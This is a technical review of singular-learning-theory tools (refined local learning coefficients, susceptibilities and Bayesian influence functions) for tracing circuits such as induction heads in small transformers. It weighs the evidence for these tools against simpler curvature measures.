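Wang and colleagues checked this with the in-context learning score, for which lower is better. They ablated one of the two induction heads, 1:6 or 1:7, throughout training, so that any remaining induction had to come from the other. In both cases, the score dropped at about the time the other head's coefficient peaked. A single coefficient estimated for both heads' weights together peaked when the intact model's score finished dropping.

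This is better evidence than a single match between a circuit and the whole-model curve. The heads have the same size and architecture and come from the same training run, so a general training trend would not explain why their curves peak at different times, each alongside the expected change in that head's behaviour. But guessing would give the right order half the time, so the strength of the result depends on how closely the dates agree. Wang and colleagues judged that from plots. They report the test for one run, but another of their seeds also developed two induction heads, so the test could be repeated there with the criteria fixed in advance.

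### A prediction about code

Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher coefficients on code than on ordinary text, because code repeats variable names and syntax. They expected heads that had memorised phrases rarely found in code to have lower coefficients on it. The estimates differed in the expected direction for both kinds of head.

The estimates also distinguished the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7. Their final coefficients were nearly identical on the Pile, but 1:6 had a much higher one on code. This led to the more specific prediction that 1:6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition common in code. Wang and colleagues then looked at the text on which ablating each head did the most damage. The examples for 1:6 contained more punctuation, special characters and syntactic patterns, while those for 1:7 looked more like natural language.

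The check could have failed, and it used activations instead of sampled weights, but it relied on reading selected examples. Comparing how much each ablation raises the loss on code and on prose would test the prediction more directly. Even a clear difference would not show that more of the head's weights are constrained on code, because the loss on code may be steeper in the same directions, which also raises the learning-coefficient estimate.

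### The multigram circuit

The refined coefficients also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that nobody had described in this model. Since the two-layer model at first behaves much like a one-layer model, they suspected that its heads would later drop some simple multigrams so that heads in different layers could jointly encode more complicated ones.

To look for this, they trained a one-layer model and used its predictions as the reference. The estimator's loss then measured how far the two-layer model's predictions were from the one-layer model's. With this loss, a head's coefficient describes how tightly the patterns that a one-layer model can predict constrain the head's weights.

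From around step 6,500, this coefficient fell for the multigram heads in the first layer but kept rising for those in the second. A fall was unsurprising for the previous-token and induction heads, which had changed function, but not for the first-layer multigram heads, because ablations suggested that they predicted multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads were forgetting simple sequences and starting to pass information to the second layer.

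They tested the idea with several other tools:

- Ablating 0:7 at step 8,500 mainly hurt the prediction of word fragments, as in "Fitzgerald" and "transient". By the end of training, it mainly hurt bracket matching, which is also the role of 1:5.
- The job of predicting "ago" in phrases such as "years ago" moved from 0:0 in the first layer to 1:0 in the second.
- Composition scores between the multigram heads of the two layers rose between steps 8,500 and 17,000, after an earlier fall.
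- Path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves its other connections intact, removed the first-layer multigram heads' contribution to 1:5. Late in training, this raised the loss on closing nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones.

The path-patching result is the most convincing because it shows that head 1:5 uses the information and that this dependence began at about the predicted time. The other findings support the same explanation but rest partly on examples. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland, a co-author, told Filan that sequences had visibly moved between layers in "a handful of cases" and that the team still did not fully understand the model.

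Finding a new circuit provides a different kind of evidence from recovering a known one. The induction heads were already known, so researchers could check the coefficient estimates against them. For the multigram circuit, the estimates suggested a hypothesis that researchers then had to test with other tools. This example shows that the coefficient can lead to a real discovery, but not how often such leads are wrong, because there is no count of the leads that failed. It also doesn't show that the coefficient was necessary, since ablations and composition scores might have revealed the circuit by themselves.

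### Other seeds and a larger model

Wang and colleagues trained three more models of the same design and sorted their heads into the clusters from the first model, using a version of K-means that compares the shapes of curves. With two clusters in the second layer, the method picked out exactly the induction heads in all three new models, though two of the models had only one induction head. Random assignment with the right cluster sizes would do this about once in 1,800 attempts. This is the strongest result for the head types, because the clusters came from a different training run. Results in the first layer were less consistent, and in one model the method failed to distinguish the current-token head from the multigram heads.

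In some of the new runs, the whole-model LLC never showed the fall that Hoogland and colleagues associated with previous-token heads, although every run developed a previous-token head and an induction head. The coefficients of the multigram heads began to fall at the end of the second stage in every run. The fall in the original model's LLC may therefore come mainly from the multigram heads, and it is not a reliable sign that the induction circuit is forming. Hoogland and colleagues saw the fall in all five of their seeds, but they used a weaker spring and a smaller nβ, which may account for some of the difference.

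Most of the evidence comes from this one architecture. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies the same model and adopts the same head labels. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a related measure to separate the heads of the induction circuit from the others in four seeds, but that measure also depends on SGLD. The main evidence from another architecture is a brief check by Wang and colleagues on Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters. The difference between the coefficients on code and on the Pile singled out its only previous-token head and separated most of its induction heads from their neighbours, with head 3:2 as an exception.

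### Leftover labels and uncertain values

Eleven of the 16 heads in the main model are multigram heads, a category for heads that did not fit elsewhere. Agreement between clusters and types therefore mostly means that the clusters separate the other five heads from these 11. The finer labels vary in quality. Bracket patterns explained 98 per cent of the affected tokens for head 1:5, but only 43 per cent for head 1:3 and 23 per cent for head 0:7. Wang and colleagues filled some of the gaps by reading examples, and they do not fully understand what the current-token head does.

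The values of the estimates are also hard to interpret. Each head has about 33,000 weights, so its coefficient could in principle be as high as about 16,000, but the estimates reach only about 70. The curvature threshold γ/nβ is about 6.7 at these settings, so the estimates must leave out most shallow directions and may depend as much on how steep the loss is as on how many directions are constrained. The sampler also had no fixed limit on how far it could move, which Ji and colleagues found to be a problem in Pythia-1B.

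Wang and colleagues do not claim that the values are accurate, but they believe the order of the heads is correct. All the heads have the same number of weights, so component size cannot distort this order, but differences in steepness could. The estimated timing of changes can also shift. When Wang and colleagues estimated the whole-model coefficient on several other datasets, the fall came between steps 5,500 and 8,000 for some of them, instead of between 6,500 and 8,500. They attribute this mainly to the larger nβ, not to the data. That shift is small compared with the gap between the two induction heads, but it is half the length of the stage.

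## Testing susceptibilities and influence measures

The refined LLC of head 1:6 was higher on code than on ordinary text. A susceptibility measures a similar response, but to a very small shift in the data. Researchers can compute it for every token in a text. Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on the same two-layer language model, whose induction heads they already knew.

### How a head responds to a change in the data

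Let L be the loss on the training data and L′ the loss on some other data, such as code. If a small share h of the training data is replaced with code, the loss becomes (1 − h)L + hL′. Now let the sampler move only one head's weights, and let φ be the amount by which L exceeds its value at the trained weights. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ over the sampler's draws changes with h, divided by nβ:

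χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, L′ − L), at h = 0.

The covariance appears because the sampler weights each setting by exp(−nβ × loss). As h grows, settings that do worse on code than on the training data get less weight. If those settings also have a high φ, the average of φ falls and the susceptibility is negative. Because the susceptibility is a covariance, researchers don't need to run the sampler again for each new kind of data.

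Replacing L′ with the loss ℓ on a single token gives a per-token susceptibility, −Cov(φ, ℓ − L). Averaging these susceptibilities over all the tokens in the new data should recover the full susceptibility. Baker and colleagues checked this for every head and dataset and found a correlation of 0.958 between the averages and the full susceptibilities.

Suppose the model has to predict the "ley" in a second "Dursley". The sampler draws two slightly damaged versions of an induction head. The first raises the average loss by 0.01 and ℓ − L for "ley" by 0.2, and the second raises them by 0.03 and 0.6. The covariance is 0.002, so the susceptibility is −0.002. Baker and colleagues call this "expression", because the changes that raise the average loss also make "ley" less likely. If damaging another head raised the average loss by the same amounts but lowered ℓ − L by 0.2 and 0.6, the susceptibility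 would be +0.002. They call this "suppression", because the intact head seems to make "ley" less likely, perhaps by raising the probability of another continuation.

Multiplying the average of φ by nβ gives the head's refined LLC estimate, so Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. The match is inexact because φ always uses the loss on the original data, while a refined LLC for the new data would use the new loss. For example, if a model has one weight and a quadratic loss with twice the curvature on the new data, the LLC is 1/2 on both datasets, but the susceptibility, leaving out the spring, is −1/(2(nβ)²). Susceptibilities can therefore respond to steepness alone, so their successes support the claim about degeneracy only indirectly.

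The estimator also makes the signs harder to interpret. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of two averages. In the product of averages, Baker and colleagues estimate the average of ℓ − L from draws in which all the model's weights move. They estimate everything else from draws in which only the head's weights move. This mismatch adds a term that is larger for fragile tokens, whose loss rises more than average when the whole model changes. A token's fragility contributes the same amount to every head's score, up to a positive factor that depends on the head. A fragile token can therefore have a positive score for every head even if no head suppresses it.

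### Separating the induction heads from the others

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and made a table for each layer, with a row for each token and a column for each of the eight heads. They rescaled the columns to have the same mean and spread, then applied principal component analysis. This method finds the combination of columns that accounts for the most variation, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

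| Component | Share in first layer | Share in second layer | Main contrast between tokens | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All alike |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against induction patterns | Induction circuit against the rest |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets against a mixture of other tokens | Includes the three bracket heads |

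The second component gave positive weights to the two induction heads in the second layer, 1:6 and 1:7, and negative weights to the other six heads in that layer. In the first layer, it gave positive weights to the previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4, and to the current-token head, 0:5. The result held in three more training runs, although different heads formed the circuit in each.

This is a good recovery of a circuit whose heads earlier work had identified from attention scores and ablations. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so a random division would isolate exactly the two induction heads less than 1 per cent of the time. The first-layer result is a little less clean. *Embryology of a Language Model* acknowledges that its definition of the induction circuit adds the current-token head to the textbook version. That head may well contribute to the circuit, but the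 evidence for this should come from an intervention.

The third component is a weaker match. It gave positive weights to the three bracket heads, but also to two others. One of these, 1:4, seems to handle phrases in which one part requires another. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is a generalised form of bracketing.

### Whether such a small share matters

The second component, which identifies the circuit, explains only 1.83 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 0.39 per cent in the second layer. These low shares matter less than they seem to, because the first component treats all heads alike and so cannot distinguish them. With the first component excluded, the second component explains about 39 per cent of the remaining variance in the first layer and 45 per cent in the second layer.

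The large first component shows that the columns are very similar, and in the second layer its share implies an average correlation of about 0.99 between the scores of any two heads. The circuit therefore appears only in small differences between nearly identical columns, where sampling errors could matter. Baker and colleagues drew ten new sets of tokens and got stable components, which rules out an accident of token choice but not an error in the sampled weights. The agreement between four training runs is better evidence, because the right heads would be unlikely to stand out in every run through random sampling errors alone.

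They also repeated the analysis with one score per head for each dataset and checkpoint, instead of one per token. The second component then explained 10.76 per cent of the variance. It again separated the six multigram heads in the second layer from the two induction heads, but no single component isolated the whole circuit.

Baker and colleagues interpret the first component as word segmentation because its scores are high at word endings and low at word starts. The estimator's shared fragility term could also account for much of this component. Word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences are often easy to predict, so their loss may rise most when the whole model changes. On patent texts, the scores for induction tokens shifted upwards for the multigram heads and, to a lesser extent, for induction head 1:6. Taken literally, a positive score would mean that 1:6 suppresses the pattern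 it predicts. It therefore makes more sense to use the signs to compare heads than to interpret each head's sign on its own.

The terms "expression" and "suppression" also lack support from other methods. If a negative susceptibility means that a head helps to predict a token, removing the head should raise the loss on that token. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with the effects of ablation for heads 0:0 and 1:2 on code and mathematics problems, and found almost no correlation. They also found no consistent relation between a head's susceptibilities and its direct contribution to the output. They see the first result as evidence that susceptibilities contain information that ablations do not. That may be right, because ablation changes a head much more than the sampler does, and other heads can compensate. But the claim that multigram heads suppress induction patterns still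 has no independent check.

### The circuit over the course of training

*Embryology of a Language Model* puts all 16 heads into one table and follows it through training. It plots the table using UMAP, which places each token in its context as a point on a plane and keeps points with similar rows close together. The points form a long, thin shape that the paper calls a rainbow serpent, with different kinds of token in different parts of the shape.

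In the UMAP pictures, the kinds of token are mostly mixed together at step 900. By step 9,000, many word starts and word endings have moved towards opposite ends, but most of the body still looks scrambled. By step 17,500, the serpent is thicker and induction tokens lie along one side, where they remain at the end of training (step 49,900). The thickening is also visible without UMAP, as the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent between steps 9,000 and 17,500.

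This agrees with the earlier dates for the circuit, since the prefix-matching score rose between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The average susceptibility of induction tokens began to rise slowly around step 2,000 and sped up sometime before step 10,000. The slow start resembles the gradual growth in the connections between the heads, and the faster rise resembles the rise in the attention scores. However, the four checkpoints were chosen from the stage boundaries in the LLC curve, so the pictures do not independently test where those boundaries lie.

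### A structure for runs of spaces

The pictures also revealed a structure that nobody had noticed in this model. By step 9,000, a group of spacing tokens had separated from the main body, and by the end of training it formed what the paper calls a spacing fin. These tokens are mostly spaces that follow other spaces, as in indented code. Tokens nearer the edge of the fin follow more spaces on average, in some cases several hundred. The paper suggests that the model has learned to distinguish these tokens by counting, perhaps using many heads together.

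The fin is probably not an artefact of the drawing method. It remained visible over a wide range of UMAP settings, and the average susceptibilities also changed with the number of preceding spaces. A fin developed in all four training runs, although it first separated from the body in only two. The tokenizer's small vocabulary probably made the fin more prominent by producing many separate space tokens.

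No one has yet found a counting mechanism. The order along the fin could instead reflect predictability, since a space after 50 others is probably easier to predict than a space after a word. The fin is an observed pattern in the susceptibilities, but what it implies about the network's computation is still a hypothesis.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the training data to see whether the fin would change too. When they replaced each run of spaces with a single space, the tokens that had formed the fin spread out and lost most of their order. In another experiment, they replaced half of the closing curly brackets, chosen at random, each with a run of 1 to 50 brackets. The retrained model developed a new fin, ordered by the number of preceding brackets.

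These experiments show that the fins depend on repeated tokens in the data, but they don't test for counting. The bracket data would allow such a test. Since every length from 1 to 50 was equally likely, a run that reaches its 11th bracket has a 1 in 40 chance of ending there, and one that reaches its 41st has a 1 in 10 chance. A model that counts should therefore assign a higher probability to the end as the run gets longer, which researchers could check directly in its predictions.

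### Reweighting the training data

Wang and Murfet's main experiment is the closest thing to a causal test of susceptibilities. If χ is the table of responses, dh a small change in the weights of the training examples, and dμ the resulting change in the average excess losses of the heads, then

dμ = χ dh.

One solves this equation for the smallest dh that produces a desired dμ. When the desired dμ is the pattern of heads in one principal component, the solution reweights the data along the matching pattern of tokens. For the second component, this means changing the weight of induction tokens.

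Wang and Murfet scored enough text for about 4,000 training steps, then trained new models for about 20,000 steps by repeating that text. They multiplied the loss on tokens with strongly negative second-component scores by 0, 1, 2 or 4, left the loss unchanged on tokens with positive scores, and used intermediate factors for tokens in between. They trained four models with each setting.

| Factor for induction-like tokens | Induction heads | Susceptibility to induction patterns | Variance in second component (one run) |
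|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | About a tenth of normal | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | Normal | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier | Rose earlier, ended slightly higher | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier, often three | Rose earlier, ended slightly higher | 2.16% |

The heads were measured with the prefix-matching and previous-token scores, which do not depend on the sampler. The models with a factor of 0 are a useful control because their architecture allows an induction circuit but almost none formed. Their susceptibilities to induction patterns were also very small, as expected if susceptibilities respond to the circuit. The second component's share is a less reliable measure of the circuit's strength, since it was lower with a factor of 4 than with a factor of 1, even though the models with a factor of 4 had more induction heads.

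The intervention was not perfectly selective. A factor of 0 also changed the susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and gave the highest loss on ordinary text of the four settings.

The experiment shows that the second component identifies tokens the circuit needs to form. But a network that gets no training signal from repeated sequences is unlikely to learn induction, so the result with a factor of 0 is not surprising. Wang and Murfet did not compare their method with the obvious alternative of using a simple rule to find repeated pairs of tokens and reweighting those. This comparison matters because scoring the text took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. The intervention also changed the data, which can affect both the circuit and the loss landscape. It is therefore good evidence that data can control the circuit, but not that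 degeneracy causes the circuit to form.

### Choosing between two algorithms

Wang and Murfet's second experiment tests the LLC more directly. Li and colleagues had trained small transformers to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. Their training data left out sequences such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network can classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The omitted sequences show which rule the network learned, because it accepts them only if it compares the counts.

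Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the free energy formula favours the solution with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 of these networks to find examples that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's. Examples that were nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end should make nesting more complex. Examples whose counts differed by two and whose closing brackets tended to run ahead of the opening ones should make counting more complex. Wang and Murfet added many examples of one kind or the other to the data, measured the LLC of existing networks on each new dataset, and trained 100 new networks on each.

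| Training data | LLC at nesting solutions | LLC at counting solutions | Mean accuracy of new networks on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested examples | Rose substantially | Barely changed | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal examples | Fell the most | Fell less | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested examples, every new network learned to count, and both this behaviour and the LLC matched the predictions. With more almost-equal examples, more networks learned nesting, as predicted, but the LLC of the counting solutions fell, although it was predicted to rise. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a theory about very small changes.

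The theory needs only the difference between the two LLCs, which moved in the right direction both times. This is encouraging, but guessing would get both directions right a quarter of the time. There is also a simpler explanation. Almost-equal examples are hard for a network that counts, because it has to distinguish equal numbers from nearly equal ones, but a network that checks nesting can often reject them early. The extra examples might therefore have favoured one rule because it was easier to learn from them, and the LLC might reflect this difference rather than cause it.

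### From heads to training examples

A Bayesian influence function applies the same covariance to pairs of examples. Let ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ be the losses on examples i and j. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define the influence of i on j as

BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ),

where the covariance is over sampled parameters near a checkpoint. This is the rate at which the average loss on j changes as example i gets more weight in training. A negative influence means that i helps the model with j, and a positive one means that it gets in the way.

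Classical influence functions serve a similar purpose but require inverting the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In a degenerate network the Hessian has no inverse, because the loss has zero curvature in some directions, so researchers usually add a small constant to make it invertible. The Bayesian version needs no inverse, but it has the same sampling problems as the LLC. Kreer and colleagues note that there is not yet a rigorous way to choose the inverse temperature and the localization strength, although both help define what is measured. They often divide the covariance by the two standard deviations to get a correlation, so that examples whose losses vary a lot do not dominate.

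Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used singular learning theory to predict how influence should change during training. Suppose the posterior is moving from one solution to another, and a share π of it is still at the first. The influence then includes the term

−π(1 − π) · dᵢ · dⱼ,

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the differences in average loss between the two solutions. If moving to the second solution lowers both losses by 1, this term is −0.09 when π is 0.9 and −0.25 when π is 0.5. If one loss falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, the term has the same size but is positive. Influence may therefore peak in the middle of a transition, and its sign may change.

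The term in this argument appears only if the samples cover both solutions, but the sampler stays close to a single checkpoint. A peak in the measured influence could therefore come from the changing shape of the loss around the network, even if the posterior is not split between two solutions.

### A network with a known learning order

Lee and colleagues first tested their predictions on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things. Earlier mathematical work had shown that such a network first learns to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then similar species such as dogs and cats.

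As expected, the dog example's influence on the sparrow example was helpful while the network was learning what animals have in common, but harmful once the network began to distinguish mammals from birds. Influence also peaked when the network's internal representations of different species began to separate. Lee and colleagues derived similar curves from the equations for gradient descent in this network, which do not involve a posterior.

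They checked the result by retraining the network without the dog example and recording how the other losses changed. The curves were similar to the measured ones, but the sampler settings had been chosen to give the best match with this retraining, so the agreement partly reflects that choice. In a second, more specific check, they removed the dog for only 100 of the 10,000 epochs and varied the timing. The effect on the cat was strongest around epoch 6,000, where the measured influence also peaked, and the effect on the sparrow was strongest earlier. This is good evidence that the measure can identify when an example matters, at least in a network with eight training examples.

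### Influence and induction in language models

Lee and colleagues then studied Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They sorted tokens into classes, such as induction patterns and brackets, and averaged the influence between classes. The influence between induction tokens began to strengthen at about step 128, peaked around step 30,000, and then weakened. They link this to earlier findings about when Pythia models learn induction. But they say the public checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 are too far apart to follow the transition in detail, which suggests that the circuit mostly formed well after step 128. The early change may reflect something simpler, such as learning that words tend to recur.

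To get a clearer view, they trained a model of the same design and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first, with no tokens shared between sequences. The influence between the repeated parts of different sequences strengthened suddenly, while influence involving the unrepeated parts stayed weak. The induction scores of the future induction heads had begun to rise just before, so the influence did not give an early warning. The result is still a convincing recovery of the known circuit, because shared tokens cannot explain the connection and the induction score is computed from attention patterns.

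At first, opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets and vice versa, but later they began to interfere with each other. Lee and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to tell the two apart. That is plausible, but they did not identify a bracket circuit in this model, so the timing of this change cannot be compared with when such a circuit formed.

Finally, they trained a transformer with 3 million parameters and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window. Without this intervention, the induction score peaked at about step 9,000. Windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, when the influence between induction tokens was quickly becoming more negative, made the induction heads form sooner. A window starting at step 2,000 barely changed when they formed, and earlier windows delayed them or prevented them from forming properly. All the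 runs had the same starting weights and data order, so the timing of the window caused the differences between them, but the experiment does not show whether other seeds would respond the same way.

The harm from early windows is hard to reconcile with Wang and Murfet's models, in which giving selected tokens four times the weight from the first step made induction heads form sooner. One possible reason is that Wang and Murfet kept the extra weight in place, while Lee and colleagues removed it after 500 steps, perhaps before the network could develop any lasting structure. Lee and colleagues also selected tokens using a simple rule for repeated pairs rather than susceptibility scores. Training several seeds with both ways of choosing tokens and both brief and permanent reweighting would show which difference matters.

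## Comparing with simpler measures

Every test so far has needed a sampler, but researchers have quicker ways to track a network during training. If one of these simpler measures changes at the same steps as the LLC and ranks the heads in the same order, the LLC may be informative but not worth the extra computation.

### The alternatives and their costs

| Measure | What it describes | What it costs |
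|---|---|---|
| Loss curve | How well the network predicts | Nothing, since training records it |
| Weight norm | Overall size of the weights | One pass over the weights, no data |
| Effective rank of weights | How many dimensions a weight matrix mostly uses | A decomposition of each matrix, no data |
| Intrinsic dimension of activations | How many dimensions nearby activations spread over | Running the network on a few thousand tokens, then a search for neighbours |
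| Fisher trace | How fast predictions change as parameters move, summed over parameters | Gradients on a sample of data |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Curvature in the steepest direction | About 100 Hessian-vector products |
| Hessian trace | Total curvature | About 50 to 100 Hessian-vector products |
| Hessian rank | Number of directions with any curvature | Up to 100 times the cost of the trace |

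For the two-layer language model, the Hessian would have about 11 trillion entries, so nobody builds it. But software can multiply it by a vector using a few times the compute of a gradient. To estimate the trace, one fills a vector v with random values of +1 and −1 and computes vᵀHv. Averaging over many vectors cancels the off-diagonal entries and leaves the sum of the diagonal. Cullen and colleagues used 100 vectors. To estimate the largest eigenvalue, one multiplies a vector by the Hessian repeatedly until it lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (2025) uses about 100 rounds. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) estimates the trace without second derivatives by using the Fisher information matrix, whose trace is an average of squared gradients. This matrix approximates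 the Hessian near a minimum if the model is well calibrated.

The LLC takes a lot of compute compared with simpler measures, though the amount depends on the precision wanted. Hoogland and colleagues spent about 200 GPU hours on the checkpoints of their main language model. With fewer sampling chains, each additional seed took about 2 TPU hours. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, George Wang and colleagues describe the Hessian trace and the LLC as needing comparable compute. They used 50 Hessian-vector products for a trace and 800 sampling steps for an LLC. The trace has a clearer advantage in tuning, because changing its estimator's settings only made it more or less noisy, while the LLC needed careful adjustment.

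### What the LLC adds in theory

Suppose a network with weights a and b outputs abx and is meant to copy its input x, so its loss is (ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function, but the Hessian trace is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. The weight norm is also about seven times as large at the second. The LLC is 1/2 at both because smooth, invertible changes of variables leave it unchanged. Cullen and colleagues use this invariance to argue against curvature measures, as do Muta and Imaizumi (2026) in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*.

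The argument works against the trace and the largest eigenvalue, but not against the Hessian rank, which is also the same in any coordinates at a minimum of the loss. It applies only to the true LLC, not to a sampler's estimate. On a quadratic loss, the estimated LLC is itself a measure of curvature, equal to half of MacKay's effective dimension, an older Hessian statistic that Muta and Imaizumi discuss. The effective dimension is the sum of μ/(μ + ε) over all curvatures μ, and the sampler's settings fix ε at γ/(nβ).

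Muta and Imaizumi prove that the Hessian rank is at most twice the LLC at any local minimum of an analytic loss. Wang and colleagues had sketched the argument in a footnote. A change of variables splits the loss into a quadratic part, with one direction for each unit of rank, and a remainder with no quadratic terms. Each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to the LLC, and the remainder never lowers it. The LLC can therefore exceed half the rank only through directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a parabola.

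The table compares three losses, each with two parameters. The last two columns give the values that perfect sampling would return at nβ = 30, first with localization strength γ = 5, which Cullen and colleagues used, and then with γ = 200, which Wang and colleagues used.

| Loss | Hessian trace | Hessian rank | LLC | Estimate, γ = 5 | Estimate, γ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
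| x² + y⁴ | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| x² | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

If training turns the third loss into the first, because an unused weight starts to matter, the trace and the rank both change, so the LLC isn't needed to detect it. If training turns the third loss into the second, only the LLC changes and every Hessian statistic stays the same. But the LLC estimate has to be sensitive enough to show the change. With γ = 200, the spring keeps y so close to zero that the quartic term adds only 0.002 to the estimate.

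This advantage doesn't matter for the known circuits with exact LLCs. In the superposition model, the LLC is half the Hessian rank, which is 14 for the pentagon and 17 for the hexagon. The formula that Cullen and colleagues derived for a generalising network is also half a count of quadratic directions. An exact Hessian rank would have distinguished these solutions just as well, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network.

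### Dating changes in transformers

Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with two measures of curvature, the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, in one run of their regression transformer, using 1,024 samples at each checkpoint. The LLC and the curvature rose together at first. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. Later both fell, until the curvature began rising again at about step 120,000. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the Hessian statistics reveal only one of the four stage boundaries.

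Comparing the measures on these four boundaries is a weak test, because the boundaries were placed using the LLC curve, so the LLC was certain to find them all. It is fairer to compare each measure with changes in the model's behaviour. At about step 23,000, the model stopped improving at using the later examples in a prompt. The Hessian curvature peaked close to that step, but the LLC has no boundary there. One near match in one run proves little, but it is as much evidence for the Hessian as the missed boundaries are against it. The loss curve, which requires no extra computation, also clearly showed two of the four boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000.

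The two-layer language model suits the comparison better because the formation of its induction circuit can be dated independently. Wang and colleagues found that the Hessian trace of the whole model changed with the LLC at about steps 900 and 8,500, but did not change with it at step 6,500. After step 17,000 the trace kept rising while the LLC nearly levelled off. The two measures agreed least reliably in the middle of training, when the induction circuit was forming.

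The short stage in which the previous-token heads appeared began at step 6,500, so the LLC does better than the trace on this run. But the LLC fell only slightly there, and Wang and colleagues did not see this fall in some of their other seeds. They computed the trace only for the original run, so the evidence that the LLC dates induction heads better than the trace comes from one boundary in one run.

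Wang and colleagues also tried the Fisher trace and the Hessian rank. The Fisher trace had roughly the same shape as the Hessian trace but was noisier. To compute it, they had to generate new text from the model at every checkpoint, and they used fewer samples than for the Hessian trace (30 texts and 5 random vectors, compared with 100 and 50).

Wang and colleagues' rank estimates did not detect the stage boundaries, but these were not really estimates of rank, because they included only large eigenvalues. One version counted eigenvalues above 500, where the largest seen in training was about 5,000. The other counted those above 7 per cent of the largest eigenvalue at that checkpoint. By the quadratic formula, their LLC sampler gives substantial weight to any direction with a curvature above about 7, so the rank estimates left out most of the directions that the LLC estimates included. They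 call the result inconclusive and suggest measuring the rank on a model small enough to compute every eigenvalue.

The clearest case for using the LLC over a simpler measure is the list-sorting transformer without normalization layers. The rank of the attention heads' matrices dropped before the heads had divided the numbers between them, whereas the LLC fell only as they did so. This result may depend on the random seed.

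### Dating grokking

Cullen and colleagues ran the largest comparison, averaging the Hessian trace and LLC over 100 seeds of a network trained on modular addition. Both measures peaked before validation accuracy rose, then fell together, so the trace alone could have been used to predict when the network would grok.

The LLC and the trace diverged only after both accuracies had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling and the trace rose. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that remained. The LLC ought to be useful for detecting this kind of change, which accuracy no longer shows. But Cullen and colleagues did not examine the circuit in this period, so there is no independent evidence that it became simpler.

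*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes another exception to the simple rule that flatter minima generalise better. In modular arithmetic, extending training from 500 to 5,000 epochs hardly changed the training loss, but the volume of the minimum shrank significantly and test accuracy rose greatly. A smaller volume is compatible with a lower LLC, because the volume depends on the loss margin used to measure it. At a margin of 0.01, the low-loss interval has length 0.2 for the loss x² and only 0.006 for 10⁸x⁴, although the second has the lower LLC.

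Training loss is a poor guide to grokking. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 small ReLU networks to add modulo 31. Before the runs began, they chose a window to study, from update 4,500 to 12,000. In that window, each run's training loss varied by less than 8 per cent and every training answer stayed correct, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to more than 90 per cent. The share of hidden activity that depends only on the sum a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Their optimizer takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, which helps the weights keep moving when the loss is flat, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary training. In a one-block transformer trained in a similar way, the training loss rose while the network generalised.

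They also tried an alternative that takes little compute. At each checkpoint they fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the unseen ones. The new layer reached 90 per cent accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The test requires answers for the unseen pairs, but no sampling and no knowledge of the Fourier circuit.

Test accuracy can also lag behind what a model has learned. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) analyse a simple model with one useful feature and many irrelevant ones. When there are nearly as many irrelevant features as training examples, the model can learn the useful feature almost fully while leftover weight on the irrelevant ones keeps test accuracy low. They warn that similar learning curves can come from different mechanisms.

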